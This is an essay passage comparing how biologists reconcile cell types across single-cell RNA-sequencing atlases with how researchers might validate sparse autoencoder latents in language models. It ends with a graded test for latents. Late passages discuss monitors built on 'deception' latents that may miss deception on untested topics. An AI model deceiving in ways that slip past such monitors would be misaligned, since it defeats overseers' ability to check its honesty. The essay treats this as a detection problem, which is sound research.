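Biologists who catalogue cell types face a similar problem. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in a cell by counting its RNA copies. Each cell becomes a vector with one count per gene, often more than 20,000 in all. Software groups cells with similar vectors into clusters, and researchers label the clusters as cell types, usually by looking for marker genes, which are much more active in one cluster than in the others. A large catalogue of this kind is called an atlas.

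Two laboratories studying the same tissue often produce different lists of cell types. Some of the differences are only in naming. *CellOntologyMapper* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples "NEUT", "dM" and "Mac1", which may refer to the same cells as another laboratory's labels. Laboratories also differ in how finely they divide cells, so one stops at "T cell" while another separates naive from effector T cells.

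The measurements also differ because some laboratories sequence whole cells and others sequence only nuclei, which lack the RNA in the rest of the cell. *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that one common method detected up to about 7,100 genes in a typical whole cell and about 4,000 in a typical nucleus.

Neuroscientists had trouble agreeing on cell types long before sequencing. In *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (2019), Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues recount how a 2005 convention settled on terms for describing certain neurons but not on a classification. They propose a shared hierarchy based on gene activity. Their best evidence comes from the mouse retina, where sequencing, recordings of activity and electron microscopy identify almost exactly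 the same 15 types of bipolar cell. They expected the cortex to be less straightforward.

### How many clusters to accept

The number of clusters found in a dataset depends partly on the clustering software's resolution setting, which the researcher chooses. A higher setting divides the cells more finely, much as a wider dictionary divides activations more finely. Zappia and Oshlack's program clustree, introduced in 2018, draws the clusters at each setting as one level of a tree and shows how cells move between clusters from one level to the next.

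Suppose a new cluster of 100 cells appears when the resolution rises. If all 100 came from the same larger cluster, the split is clean. If 55 came from one cluster and 45 from another, the software has redrawn a boundary, which suggests that the resolution may be too high. clustree shows how cells move between clusters but doesn't test whether a split could be due to chance.

An ordinary significance test can't settle this either, because the software has already chosen the two groups to be different. Suppose a gene's activity follows a single bell curve across 100 cells, and the software splits the cells at the middle of the curve. The averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and a t-test gives a t-statistic of about 13, which would normally be overwhelming evidence for two groups.

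Clustering can split even a single population of cells, so Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2023), in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, test whether each split could have arisen that way. They fit a one-population model to the cells, simulate new data from it and cluster the simulated data in the same way. They accept a split only if the real clusters are more distinct than the simulated ones would normally be.

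CHOIR, a program that Petersen, Mucke and Corces published in 2025, starts by dividing cells into too many clusters. It then trains classifiers to tell neighbouring clusters apart and merges two clusters if the classifiers do no better than they do with shuffled labels. A cluster that passes this test could still reflect how one laboratory handled its cells, so biologists also check whether it appears in other laboratories' data.

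### Predicting one dataset's labels from another's

Crow, Paul and colleagues (2018) developed a method called MetaNeighbor for this check in *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data*. It has four steps:

1. Choose the genes whose activity varies most between cells.
2. Compute the rank correlation between every pair of cells across those genes, and rescale the results to similarities $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1.
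3. Hide the labels of one dataset. Score each of its cells $i$ for a type $t$ in the other datasets by the share of its total similarity that goes to cells of that type:

$$v_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in t} s_{ij}}{\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

4. Reveal the labels and check whether the cells of the corresponding type have the highest scores.

The result is an AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen cell of the right type ranks above a randomly chosen cell of another type. Cells are ranked only against others from the hidden dataset, so a technical difference that affects all of them equally should have little effect on the result.

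MetaNeighbor distinguished excitatory from inhibitory neurons across datasets with an AUROC of 0.99. To make the task harder, Crow and colleagues replaced nearly 90% of the excitatory neurons' gene values with values from inhibitory neurons. The AUROC was still about 0.71, even when excitatory neurons made up only 1% of the cells. Random sets of genes gave an AUROC of 0.69 on the original task, so the difference between these two classes is spread over much of the genome.

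They then compared the 45 subtypes listed across three studies of inhibitory neurons in the mouse cortex. They looked for pairs that were each other's best match or had an AUROC of at least 0.95. By these criteria, 24 subtypes replicated, forming 11 groups.

One of the three studies defined its six subtypes with genetic labels, and the cells' shapes and electrical behaviour were also known. All six had a match. The other two studies defined 39 subtypes in total by clustering, and 18 of these had a match. The six may have had an advantage because some were broad. For example, nearly all the subtypes of one large family in another study scored above 0.9 against the same one of the six. Crow and colleagues also call their estimates optimistic, since most of the clusters were themselves based on gene activity. They think other kinds of data are needed to establish the types more firmly.

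An AUROC also depends heavily on which cells are in the comparison. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 cells, of which 100 belong to the right cluster and 100 to a very similar one. If MetaNeighbor ranks both clusters above all other cells but can't distinguish between the two at all, the AUROC is still 0.995.

A stricter version therefore compares only the two closest candidates, and would give 0.5 in this example. *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass* calls this version one-vs-best. *How many markers are needed to robustly determine a cell's type?* counts two clusters as the same type only if each is the other's best match and the one-vs-best score is above 0.7 in both directions.

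### From the motor cortex to the whole brain

Yao and colleagues used MetaNeighbor in a consortium project on the mouse motor cortex, a brain region involved in movement. They had seven RNA datasets and two more that measured how cells regulate their genes, one through chemical marks on DNA (methylation) and one through how accessible the DNA is (open chromatin). The number of types depended on the data and the test:

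| Data and method | Number of types |
|---|---|
| Seven RNA datasets, clustered together | 116 |
| RNA datasets clustered separately, types that replicate in at least two | 70 |
| RNA and gene regulation combined | 56 |
| DNA methylation alone | 42 |
| Open chromatin alone | 33 |

The 70 replicating clusters had an AUROC above 0.7. They come from clustering each dataset separately, so they aren't simply a subset of the 116. The other types may still be real despite the low numbers in the last two rows. The methylation dataset had fewer than 10,000 cells, compared with more than 500,000 for RNA, and combining the data revealed types that neither regulation dataset had shown alone. Two programs for combining the data each produced 56 types, and their results largely matched.

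Here too, replicability depended on resolution. With three widely used analysis packages, it was lower when the team divided the cells into 30 or more clusters.

The atlas also supported a type that anatomists had only recently identified in the motor cortex. Two clusters with more than 99,000 cells had gene activity typical of layer 4, which anatomists traditionally thought this region lacked. These cells made up at least 18% of the excitatory neurons in every dataset. The evidence for this type goes beyond clustering, because staining confirmed the activity of its marker genes in brain tissue and spatial data placed such cells in the middle layers. The consortium's overview, *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex*, draws on eleven companion studies that also covered the cells' positions, shapes, electrical behaviour and wiring.

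Whole-brain atlases are much larger. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* divides about 4 million cells from the mouse brain into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. Another team's atlas, made by sequencing 4.4 million nuclei, has 5,030 clusters. French, Suresh and Gillis (2025) compared the two atlases in *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*.

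The two atlases have similar numbers of clusters, but many of the clusters don't match clearly. Only 2,009 pairs of clusters were each other's best match, covering 38% of the clusters in the first atlas and 40% of those in the second. Almost every cluster had a counterpart with an AUROC above 0.95, but when French and colleagues compared only the two closest candidates, the average AUROC fell to about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

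Some of the 2,009 pairs could also be due to chance. Suppose the atlases agreed perfectly down to the 1,201 supertypes, but the best matches within each supertype were random. With $n$ clusters in one atlas and $m$ in the other, there are $nm$ possible pairs, and each is reciprocal with probability $1/(nm)$. Chance alone would therefore produce an average of one reciprocal pair per supertype, or about 1,200 in total.

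The positions of the cells in the brain are better evidence. The centres of paired clusters were 0.43 mm apart on average, compared with 0.95 mm for the next-best candidates, although neither the clustering nor the matching used location. French and colleagues also checked 17,450 genes that the matching had not used. Across the paired clusters, a gene's activity in one atlas usually resembled the same gene's activity in the other more than it resembled that of other genes. Many of the pairs are therefore probably right, although the number of pairs is weak evidence by itself.

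Agreement looks better when counted by cells instead of clusters. The paired clusters contain 50% of the cells in the first atlas and 76% of the nuclei in the second. But the ten largest clusters contain 29% of the cells and 52% of the nuclei, so these shares depend on a few common types. Agreement was high in the cerebellum, which has fewer types, and low in the hypothalamus, which has many.

Marker genes identified clusters poorly. The atlases list a median of four per cluster. A cluster's own cells usually score higher on these genes than most other cells do, with an average AUROC above 0.92, but for about 94% of clusters the markers fitted some other cluster better. Short lists of marker genes can therefore make clusters look more distinct than they are.

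A high percentage of "mapped" clusters can also be misleading. One DNA methylation study mapped 88% of the clusters in the first atlas to at least one of its own groups, but only 145 pairs were one-to-one.

### Matching types at different depths

Best matches don't show whether one laboratory's type contains several of another's. treeArches, which Michielsen, Lotfollahi and colleagues (2023) present in *Single-cell reference mapping to construct and extend cell-type hierarchies*, is designed to find such relations. It first places the datasets in a shared space that reduces technical differences. An earlier program called scHPL then trains a classifier on each dataset and uses it to label the cells of the other. Suppose dataset A has T cells and B cells, while dataset B has CD4 T cells, CD8 T cells, B cells and mast cells:

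| Type | A's classifier on B's cells | B's classifier on A's cells | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B cells | "B cell" | "B cell" | Match |
| T cells | "T cell" for both CD4 and CD8 | Some "CD4 T cell", some "CD8 T cell" | Split from A to B, merge from B to A |
| Mast cells | Rejected | Label not used | New type in B |

The last row requires a classifier that can leave a cell unlabelled. scHPL rejects a cell if its most likely label has a probability below 0.5, if the cell is too far from its nearest neighbours in the training data, or if a compressed description based on the training data reconstructs it poorly. When Michielsen and colleagues turned off all three rules, scHPL placed red blood cells from one dataset under a group of immune cells from another.

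To test treeArches, they took blood and bone marrow datasets with known labels and merged some of the labels to create different depths. They then compared the links it found with the correct ones:

| Method | Missing links | Wrong links |
|---|---|---|
| treeArches | 2 | 0 |
| FR-Match | 7 | 11 |
| MetaNeighbor | 11 | 8 |

The comparison favours treeArches, because the other two methods compare datasets in pairs and don't build hierarchies. But its two missing links may not be errors. They appear to involve megakaryocyte progenitors, a label used in all three datasets. The marker genes suggested that the cells with this label were platelets in the two blood datasets and early red blood cells in the bone marrow, so the original labels were probably wrong.

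Matching cell types is harder in real atlases. When Michielsen and colleagues used the treeArches method to add 77 types from one study to an atlas of the human lung, it treated 16 as new and could not place 12, mostly because several types in the study overlapped with several in the atlas. Some of the failures suggested labelling mistakes in the study.

A cell type can count as a match even when many of its cells do not. In lungs with fibrosis, the classifier recognised 750 cells of one macrophage type and rejected 486, so the type still counted as a match. The clearest difference between the two groups was that *SPP1*, a gene associated with the disease, was much more active in the rejected cells. A researcher who didn't look at those cells would have missed a likely disease-related subtype.

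*Automatic cell-type harmonization and integration across Human Cell Atlas datasets* (2023) introduced CellHint, which measures how far each cell is from every type in every dataset and assigns it to the nearest type in each. CellHint adds the datasets one at a time and records how their types relate. Its tutorial uses about 200,000 spleen cells from four studies, which had used 102 labels in total, and CellHint reduces these labels to 47 detailed types in 26 unconnected groups.

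The three studies labelled plasma cells at different levels of detail. The first had separate labels for plasma cells and their precursors, plasmablasts. The second divided plasma cells into two kinds by the antibody they make, and the third labelled all of these cells "plasma cell". CellHint correctly recovered the hierarchy among these labels. But it also placed one study's "cycling" (dividing) cells under monocytes in the second study and under blood-forming stem cells in the third. Monocytes and blood-forming stem cells are quite different, so a person still has to check the table.

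In *Cross-dataset annotation harmonization for cell-type hierarchy construction*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested scHPL, treeArches and CellHint on simulated and real data. All three did well on simple simulated data without technical differences, but none did well on whole-organ atlases of the lung and heart. scHPL scored relatively well on one measure for these atlases, mainly because it discarded many labels, so judging a method only by the types it keeps can be misleading.

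Zhou and colleagues also built their own program, OTHarmonizer, using a version of optimal transport that doesn't have to match everything. It moves only a fraction of the cells:

$$0.4 \times \frac{\text{cells in the smaller dataset}}{\text{cells in the larger dataset}}$$

With 5,000 and 10,000 cells, OTHarmonizer moves 20%, so cells that lack a good counterpart can stay unmatched. It treats two types as equal if more than 65% of what leaves each one goes to the other. If this holds in only one direction, one type may be a subtype of the other. OTHarmonizer led in all the simulations and did better than the older programs on several real datasets, but it had trouble with whole organs. Its fixed cut-offs are a weakness because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the results are sensitive to thresholds.

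Better software can't solve every case. Suppose one study groups populations 1 and 2 and keeps 3 separate, while another groups 2 and 3 and keeps 1 separate. The two groups overlap, but neither contains the other, so no tree can include both. The same happens if one laboratory sorts cells by what they are doing and another by where they are. Programs that always return a tree will hide this conflict, although OTHarmonizer also reports the shares that moved between types, which can reveal it.

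### When integration creates or removes differences

Many of these methods rely on integration software, which is meant to remove technical differences between datasets and keep biological ones, but often can't distinguish them. Suppose one laboratory sequenced only CD4 T cells and another only CD8 T cells, and the average activity of a gene differs by 3 units, of which 2 are biological and 1 is technical. A program that assumes both laboratories sampled the same cell types will remove all 3 units, and the two types will look identical. If a program removes too little of the technical difference, cells of one type sequenced in different laboratories will look like two types.

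Integration can distort a catalogue by mixing unrelated cells or by leaving related cells too far apart. Zhou and colleagues warn that if it wrongly mixes unrelated cells, the matching software may report false matches or false subtypes. treeArches failed to match Sncg, a subclass of inhibitory neurons, between mice and marmosets because the cells were still too far apart after integration, even though their marker genes agreed fairly well. It found the match when its classifier used more neighbours. When French and colleagues compared the average profiles of the clusters in the two whole-brain atlases without integration, the profiles grouped more by atlas than by cell type.

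In *multiVIB*, Xu, Fleming and colleagues (2025) describe a useful test for false matches. Some instruments measure RNA and open chromatin in the same cell, so researchers know which measurements belong together. Xu and colleagues hid this information for three types of blood cell and had five programs match the measurements. Their own program, also called multiVIB, did best, and the others got worse as the shared space gained dimensions.

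The test can't cover data for which nobody knows the right answer. When Xu and colleagues used multiVIB to transfer labels in the mouse motor cortex, accuracy was 69% for open chromatin but 32% for a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA. They suggest that the mark reflects a different aspect of cell identity, but a failure of integration could also explain the low accuracy.

### Mapping labels to a shared vocabulary

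Biologists can also compare the labels without using the gene counts. The Cell Ontology is a standard vocabulary of about 3,000 cell types, arranged from broad to narrow. *LLM-based cell type annotation harmonization across single-cell studies using GCTHarmony* (Zhang and Ji, 2026) describes a program that translates a laboratory's labels into Cell Ontology terms. GPT-4o writes a one-sentence description of each label, an embedding model turns the description into a vector, and the program picks the term whose description vector has the highest cosine similarity to it.

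Restricting the answer to existing terms matters because GPT-4o often gave terms outside the ontology when Zhang and Ji simply asked it for the right one. This happened for more than 10% of its answers in about three-quarters of the test cases, each of which was one tissue in one dataset. GCTHarmony's terms had an average agreement score of 0.945 with terms assigned by hand. Agreement will probably be lower in ordinary use, because the program chooses from 424 common terms by default and the test left out labels whose correct term was not among them. In a typical test case, the common terms covered only about 80% of the correct ones.

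CellOntologyMapper, the program by Zeng and colleagues, also uses a language model to expand abbreviations, based on the tissue and other details of the experiment. Its accuracy on the Cell Ontology was 0.835, but its specificity was only 0.46, which suggests that it often accepts terms it should reject.

GCTHarmony reconciles labels with different levels of detail by replacing each term with the broadest related term that any of the studies used. If one study has "T cell" and another has "effector CD8 T cell", both become "T cell". This makes cell proportions easier to compare across studies, but it discards detail. If even one study used "leukocyte", every kind of T cell and B cell in the other studies would become "leukocyte".

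Matching labels also can't detect when two laboratories have given the same name to different cells. A program given only the label "megakaryocyte progenitor" would merge the platelets and early red blood cells that treeArches kept apart. In *A multi-organ map of the human immune system*, which covers 29 million cells, Mangiola, Milton and colleagues (2024) supplemented each study's original labels with three more, assigned by comparing the cells with reference datasets.

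All four labels matched for 87% of cell identities. Most differences were between closely related types, such as naive and memory T cells, or over whether a cell was activated. But the labels also differed on natural killer cells and memory CD8 T cells, which are more distantly related but have similar gene activity. Agreement also varied by sequencing method, and for three methods all four labels matched on fewer than a quarter of the cells.

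## What the cell-type disputes teach about model features

Biologists disagree about whether cell types have sharp boundaries, whether a temporary condition can create a new type, and whether gene activity is enough to define one. Better matching software can't settle these disputes, because they are about what should count as a cell type. Each dispute has a counterpart for model features, though the comparison fails in some respects.

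Gilpin (2025), in *The cell as a token*, applies ideas from language models to biology and suggests using SAEs on gene data. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability should borrow from neuroscience, but acknowledge that differences between brains and artificial networks limit this. Nobody seems to have published a study running the cell-matching programs on SAE latents, so the borrowed methods below are proposals.

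### Sharp boundaries or gradients

In a 2022 review, the neuroscientist Hongkui Zeng writes that broad groups of neurons usually have clear gaps between them, while closely related types often shade into one another. Cells at the two ends of such a range differ clearly in gene activity, but the range has no obvious dividing point. Zeng therefore considers a hierarchy more meaningful than an exact number of types. Doyle (2022) notes in *Cell types as species* that some researchers go further and reject fixed types altogether.

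Gradients in gene activity might come from noisy sequencing, so it helps to measure other properties of the same cells. For *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* (2020), Scala, Kobak and colleagues recorded the electrical activity of individual neurons, stained them to reveal their shape, and sequenced their RNA. They could assign 1,227 neurons to known types. Broad families differed clearly in shape and firing, but within a family these properties often changed smoothly from one type to the next.

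Across 200 pairs of types from the same family, the difference in gene activity correlated with the difference in electrical behaviour at 0.60. That correlation doesn't establish a gradient, because separate types can also be more or less alike. Individual neurons also filled the space between types, which is better evidence of a gradient.

Latents such as "cold" and "hot" might likewise stand for separate features or tile one manifold. Clustering software can also tile a continuum. The mixture model in *Classes and continua of hippocampal CA1 inhibitory neurons revealed by single-cell transcriptomics* puts cells with the same average gene activity in one cluster but splits a gradient into several, so the paper tests for real gaps. For each cell left out when fitting the classes, it compares how well two classes explain the cell's gene activity. A histogram of the results for basket cells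 and axo-axonic cells, two kinds of inhibitory neuron, had two separate humps, whereas a gradient should give one broad hump.

Researchers could run the same test on two neighbouring latents, using the model's activations because an SAE sets weak latents to zero and could create a gap that the model doesn't have. The text can also create gaps, since most writing about temperature uses a few words such as "cold" and "warm". The test therefore needs prompts that cover the whole range evenly. These are easy to write, which makes intermediate cases easier to study in models than in biology, where researchers can't produce intermediate neurons on demand.

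The comparison between cell types and latents fails for activations that fall between two latents. A neuron halfway between two types is usually an intermediate cell, but a token that activates both "cold" and "hot" might reflect one intermediate temperature, as in a sentence about lukewarm water, or two separate ones, as in a sentence about a cold drink on a hot day.

*Pareto optimality reveals an atlas of cellular archetypes* offers a compromise between the two views by treating cells of one type as performing several distinct functions in varying proportions, so discrete functions can produce continuous variation. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg similarly argue that 12 features, one for each month, can produce a ring of dates.

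### Gene programs as a closer counterpart

Clustering gives each cell one type, whereas a token activates many latents at once. Gene expression programs are a better match for latents. A program is a set of genes that tend to be active together, and one cell can use several. Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, write the data as

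$$X \approx UG$$

Each row of $X$ is a cell, each row of $G$ is a program with a weight for every gene, and $U$ records how much each cell uses each program. Apart from the decoder bias, an SAE's reconstruction has the same form, with the latents' values in $U$ and their decoder directions in $G$.

The programs also change from run to run. Kotliar and colleagues simulated 15,000 cells with known programs and ran three factorization methods 200 times each on the same data. The solutions varied, and many of them split one true program into several or merged several into one. They addressed this by building a consensus:

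1. Run the method many times.
2. Discard programs that resemble few others from the combined runs, since these are often noise, splits or merges.
3. Group the remaining programs by similarity and take the median of each group.
4. Keep these medians fixed and recompute how much each cell uses them.

The consensus recovered the true programs more often than single runs did, especially for the two methods that varied most. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly pooled latents from several SAEs, but kept individual latents instead of averaging groups of them.

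The success may not carry over to SAEs. Kotliar and colleagues found 31 programs among thousands of genes in a dataset of 52,600 cells from brain organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory). But SAE dictionaries usually have far more latents than the activation has dimensions, which leaves many more ways to build the same reconstruction. Averaging could also blur two similar latents into one that no run learned. Discarding unusual components can also remove rare concepts. When the simulation used realistic proportions of cell types, the consensus missed some programs from rare cell types.

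The researcher also has to choose the number of programs, much as an SAE researcher chooses the width. *An integrated single-cell RNA-seq map of human neuroblastoma tumors and preclinical models* notes that no existing method could determine this number in advance, so similar datasets could yield inconsistent programs. Kotliar and colleagues choose it by weighing reconstruction error against stability across runs. Song and colleagues recommend a similar approach for choosing an SAE's sparsity level. Both approaches share a weakness, because every run can produce the same mixture.

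### Types and passing states

A cell that is dividing or fighting an infection changes its gene activity without necessarily becoming a different type. Zeng calls such a temporary or responsive condition a state. Microglia, the brain's main immune cells, look fairly uniform in healthy adults but vary much more during development and disease. Domcke and Shendure (2023), in *A reference cell tree will serve science better*, instead call a difference a state only if it doesn't affect what the cell can develop into.

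RNA sequencing measures cells at a single moment, so it can't show directly whether a difference between them will last. This is an old problem with immune cells, which change whenever they respond to their surroundings. *Cell type discovery and representation* discusses whether such a response creates a new type, and *Standardizing Cell Ontology terms for cross-study integration in the female reproductive tract* still describes distinguishing types from states as a major challenge.

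A cell's state can also mislead matching software. Michielsen and colleagues expected certain dendritic cells, a kind of immune cell, to match exactly across two datasets, but the matching software treeArches classed one population as a subtype of the other. They found 85 genes that were more active in the cells the classifier had rejected than in those it had accepted. Of these genes, 41 belonged to a set involved in cell division, so the rejected cells were probably just dividing.

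An identity program belongs to one type of cell, while an activity program can appear in many. Kotliar and colleagues tell them apart by looking at which programs occur together. In the organoids, 28 of the 31 programs seemed to mark identities. The other three appeared alongside many unrelated programs, as expected of processes such as cell division.

Latents could be sorted in the same way. A latent for algebra occurs with a narrow range of other latents, while one for French text can occur with almost any topic. Many properties that matter for safety, such as deception, probably also occur across topics. But a dictionary might contain only latents for "deception in negotiations" and "deception in card games", and a monitor built on these could miss deception in other settings.

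Clustering makes a similar mistake with cells. In simulations by Kotliar and colleagues, it assigned genes from the shared activity to the individual cell types that carried it out. To look for this mistake in an SAE, researchers could write honest and deceptive versions of prompts on many topics, then learn a direction that separates the two versions on some of those topics. If the same direction also separates them on the remaining topics, the model probably has a general feature that the SAE has split.

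The word "state" doesn't transfer well to model features, though. A cell persists while its states change, but an activation exists only for one token at one layer. We therefore can't use how long a property lasts to distinguish type-like features from state-like ones. It is more useful to ask whether the property can combine with many others.

Researchers who study models can also run the same text twice with one word changed and compare the activations directly. Sequencing destroys the cell, so biologists have to compare different cells before and after a change. *What is a cell type?* (Fleck, Camp and Treutlein, 2023) proposes that cell atlases should next chart the effects of perturbations in human model systems. The equivalent experiment on a language model is much easier, so researchers have less reason to rely on a catalogue of latents alone.

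### Whether gene activity is enough

Yuste and colleagues want gene activity to be the core of the classification because researchers can measure it systematically in huge numbers of cells. They accept that it omits a cell's developmental history. Some long-range connections may also form early in life and have little to do with the genes active in the adult.

Domcke and Shendure consider gene activity alone a poor basis for defining cell types. Clusters change with the measuring technology and the amount of data, and software can keep subdividing them. Biologists can often separate species by whether they interbreed, but a cell atlas has no equally clear rule for when to stop splitting clusters, so better data would produce more types.

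One proposal is a tree that records both how cells descend from the fertilised egg and which genes are active along the way. Patterns that stay the same across individuals would set its level of detail. The proposal doesn't rely on descent alone because cells with different origins can be very similar. In the worm *C. elegans*, for example, neurons called IL1 and IL2 come from different founder cells but have almost indistinguishable gene activity.

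For complex animals, the tree is so far only a plan, and it relies on tracing development with gene-editing methods that researchers can't use in people. Zeng's more practical approach starts with gene activity and uses shape, wiring and function to decide which types to divide or combine. This works best in the mouse retina, where independent studies of anatomy, function and gene activity each found about 130 types of neuron. In the cortex, the paths of long nerve fibres vary in ways that don't readily match the gene-based types. One study of inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex therefore used an intermediate level of detail, at which gene activity, shape and electrical behaviour agreed.

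A latent's direction and the inputs that activate it correspond to a cell's gene activity, and its effect on the model's output corresponds to a cell's function. Descent has no good counterpart. Researchers can save copies of a model during training and see when a feature appears, but features don't arise by dividing in two as cells do, so the fact that "animal" appears before "dog" doesn't make it an ancestor of "dog".

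The rule about patterns that stay the same across individuals is easier to borrow, provided we match the right things. SAEs trained with different seeds on one model are like repeated clusterings of the same tissue sample, while a second model trained from scratch is like a second individual. Agreement between seeds can therefore help set the level of detail for one model, but it doesn't show that other models share a feature. A feature can also be real in one model without existing in others.

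The evidence from the retina is convincing because the different measurements could have disagreed. Measurements of latents are often less independent. In the linear approximation of Suvorikova and colleagues, the similarity of two latents' effects can't exceed their co-activation, so comparing their effects partly repeats what their activity already showed. A better check is whether a latent has the effect its description predicts. If a latent supposedly represents French, strengthening it should make the model write in French without changing the topic.

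Independent evidence is sometimes easier to find in biology. The forum post *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* argues that models trained on cell data are good for testing interpretability methods, because researchers can check the results against pathway databases and large gene-perturbation experiments. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applies SAEs to two such models, Geneformer and scGPT, and reports that the latents match much of what biologists know about how genes group together but capture little of how genes control one another. A dictionary can therefore look well organised and still miss the causal relations a researcher cares about.

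### Matching a split latent in both directions

Cross-prediction, the method treeArches uses to relate cell types, would also help with latents that split. Suppose a small dictionary has a "mathematics" latent that is active on 1,000 tokens of a test text, always at the same strength. A larger dictionary has latents for algebra, geometry and statistics. They are active on separate sets of 500, 300 and 150 of those tokens, again at constant strength, and on no others. The co-activation of the mathematics latent with each of them is then

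$$\rho = \frac{n_{\text{shared}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{maths}}\; n_{\text{other}}}}$$

where each $n$ is a number of tokens. For algebra this gives $500/\sqrt{1000 \times 500}$, or 0.71.

| Latent | Co-activation | Share of the mathematics tokens it covers | Share of its own tokens on which "mathematics" is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.71 | 50% | 100% |
| Geometry | 0.55 | 30% | 100% |
| Statistics | 0.39 | 15% | 100% |

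With a threshold of 0.7, a researcher would wrongly report one match and two new features. The last two columns show that the "mathematics" latent has split, because each of the three latents lies entirely within it and together they cover 95% of it.

A single score can't show this, because $\rho^2$ is the product of the two shares. For algebra, the product is 0.5 × 1, so the score is 0.71. Two latents that are each active on 1,000 tokens and share 707 of them also score 0.71, although neither is part of the other. Real latents vary in activation strength, so a researcher would use shares of each latent's squared activation instead of token counts.

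The larger dictionary may have no latent for the remaining 50 tokens, or a more specific latent may have absorbed them. If they all activate a latent for typesetting code that is active on 2,000 tokens in total, that latent covers 5% of the mathematics tokens, and "mathematics" is active on only 2.5% of the typesetting latent's tokens. The two latents then overlap slightly, and neither belongs under the other. Reading the 50 tokens could explain the overlap, as comparing accepted and rejected cells did for the dendritic cells.

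Before accepting the split, the researcher should compare the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance. If "mathematics" is active on 1% of a 100,000-token test text, it would share about five tokens by chance with an unrelated latent that is active as often as "algebra". It would share about 200 with an unrelated latent that is active on a fifth of all tokens.

The percentages could also depend on a few documents. Tokens from the same textbook aren't independent evidence, so Suvorikova and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling whole documents. They also use one set of documents to choose which latents to test and another to test them. Rare latents need particular care. In one dataset, treeArches wrongly identified two cell types as new when it had only 21 and 18 cells of those types, while the others averaged more than 1,000.

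Finally, the researcher should retrain the larger dictionary with another seed. Suppose the new latents cover the same 950 tokens, but one of them combines 250 of the algebra tokens with 200 of the geometry tokens. "Mathematics" has again split cleanly, but the boundary has moved. The broad latent would then be a better unit than any of its pieces, and mathematical topics might form a gradient at this level of detail.

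### A graded test for a latent

Biologists have no agreed standard for adding a new cell type to a catalogue, and *Cell type discovery and representation* lists the validation a new type should need as an open problem. But the disputes suggest what kinds of evidence to collect, and in roughly what order. The test below adapts those kinds of evidence to latents.

| Grade | Evidence | What a researcher can claim |
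|---|---|---|
| 0 | One dictionary and a plausible description | A hypothesis to test |
| 1 | The latent recurs under new seeds, in both direction and activity, well above chance | A reproducible pattern in this model's activations |
| 2 | It keeps a match, or splits or merges cleanly, when the width, sparsity level and training text change | A pattern with a known place among broader and narrower ones |
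| 3 | A measurement that played no part in finding the latent supports its description | Probably a property that the model represents, and one it uses if the measurement is an intervention |

Suppose a "mathematics" feature appears under nearly every seed and always splits cleanly in larger dictionaries. It would reach grade 2. To test it for grade 3, researchers could remove it and check whether the model gets worse at mathematics but not at subjects with similar vocabulary, such as accounting.

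Researchers could also remove the algebra, geometry and statistics features one at a time. If removing each feature harms performance only on its own subject, the finer division is worth keeping. If all three removals have the same effect, the model may not use the distinction at this layer, and "mathematics" is probably the right level. Zeng proposes the same approach to disputes over how to divide cell types, which is to look at what the cells do.

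The grades should also detect mixtures. A "blue square" latent could recur under every seed and reach grade 1, but it should split into "blue" and "square" at grade 2, when the dictionary allows more latents to be active. If it doesn't split because blue and square nearly always occur together in the training text, researchers can give the model blue circles and red squares. A latent that responds about half as strongly to each as it does to blue squares is probably a mixture.

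A low grade means that the evidence for a feature is weak, not that the feature doesn't exist. For example, a latent for a rare disease is worth retesting with dictionaries trained on more medical text. For a continuous concept, individual latents may fail grade 1 while the group of latents passes, so the group should receive the grade.

Each grade needs numerical cut-offs, which will be somewhat arbitrary. When Michielsen and colleagues changed the thresholds at which treeArches rejects cells, some pairs of cell types that had matched exactly became a type and its subtype. Researchers should therefore publish the recurrence rates and the shares in both directions alongside the grade.

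The grade a latent needs depends on how people will use it. Grade 0 is enough for a hypothesis that someone will test by other means, but a company that cites an inactive "deception" latent as evidence that its model is honest needs grade 3. The company should also test the latent on examples of deception across many topics and check whether narrower latents are active on any examples it misses.
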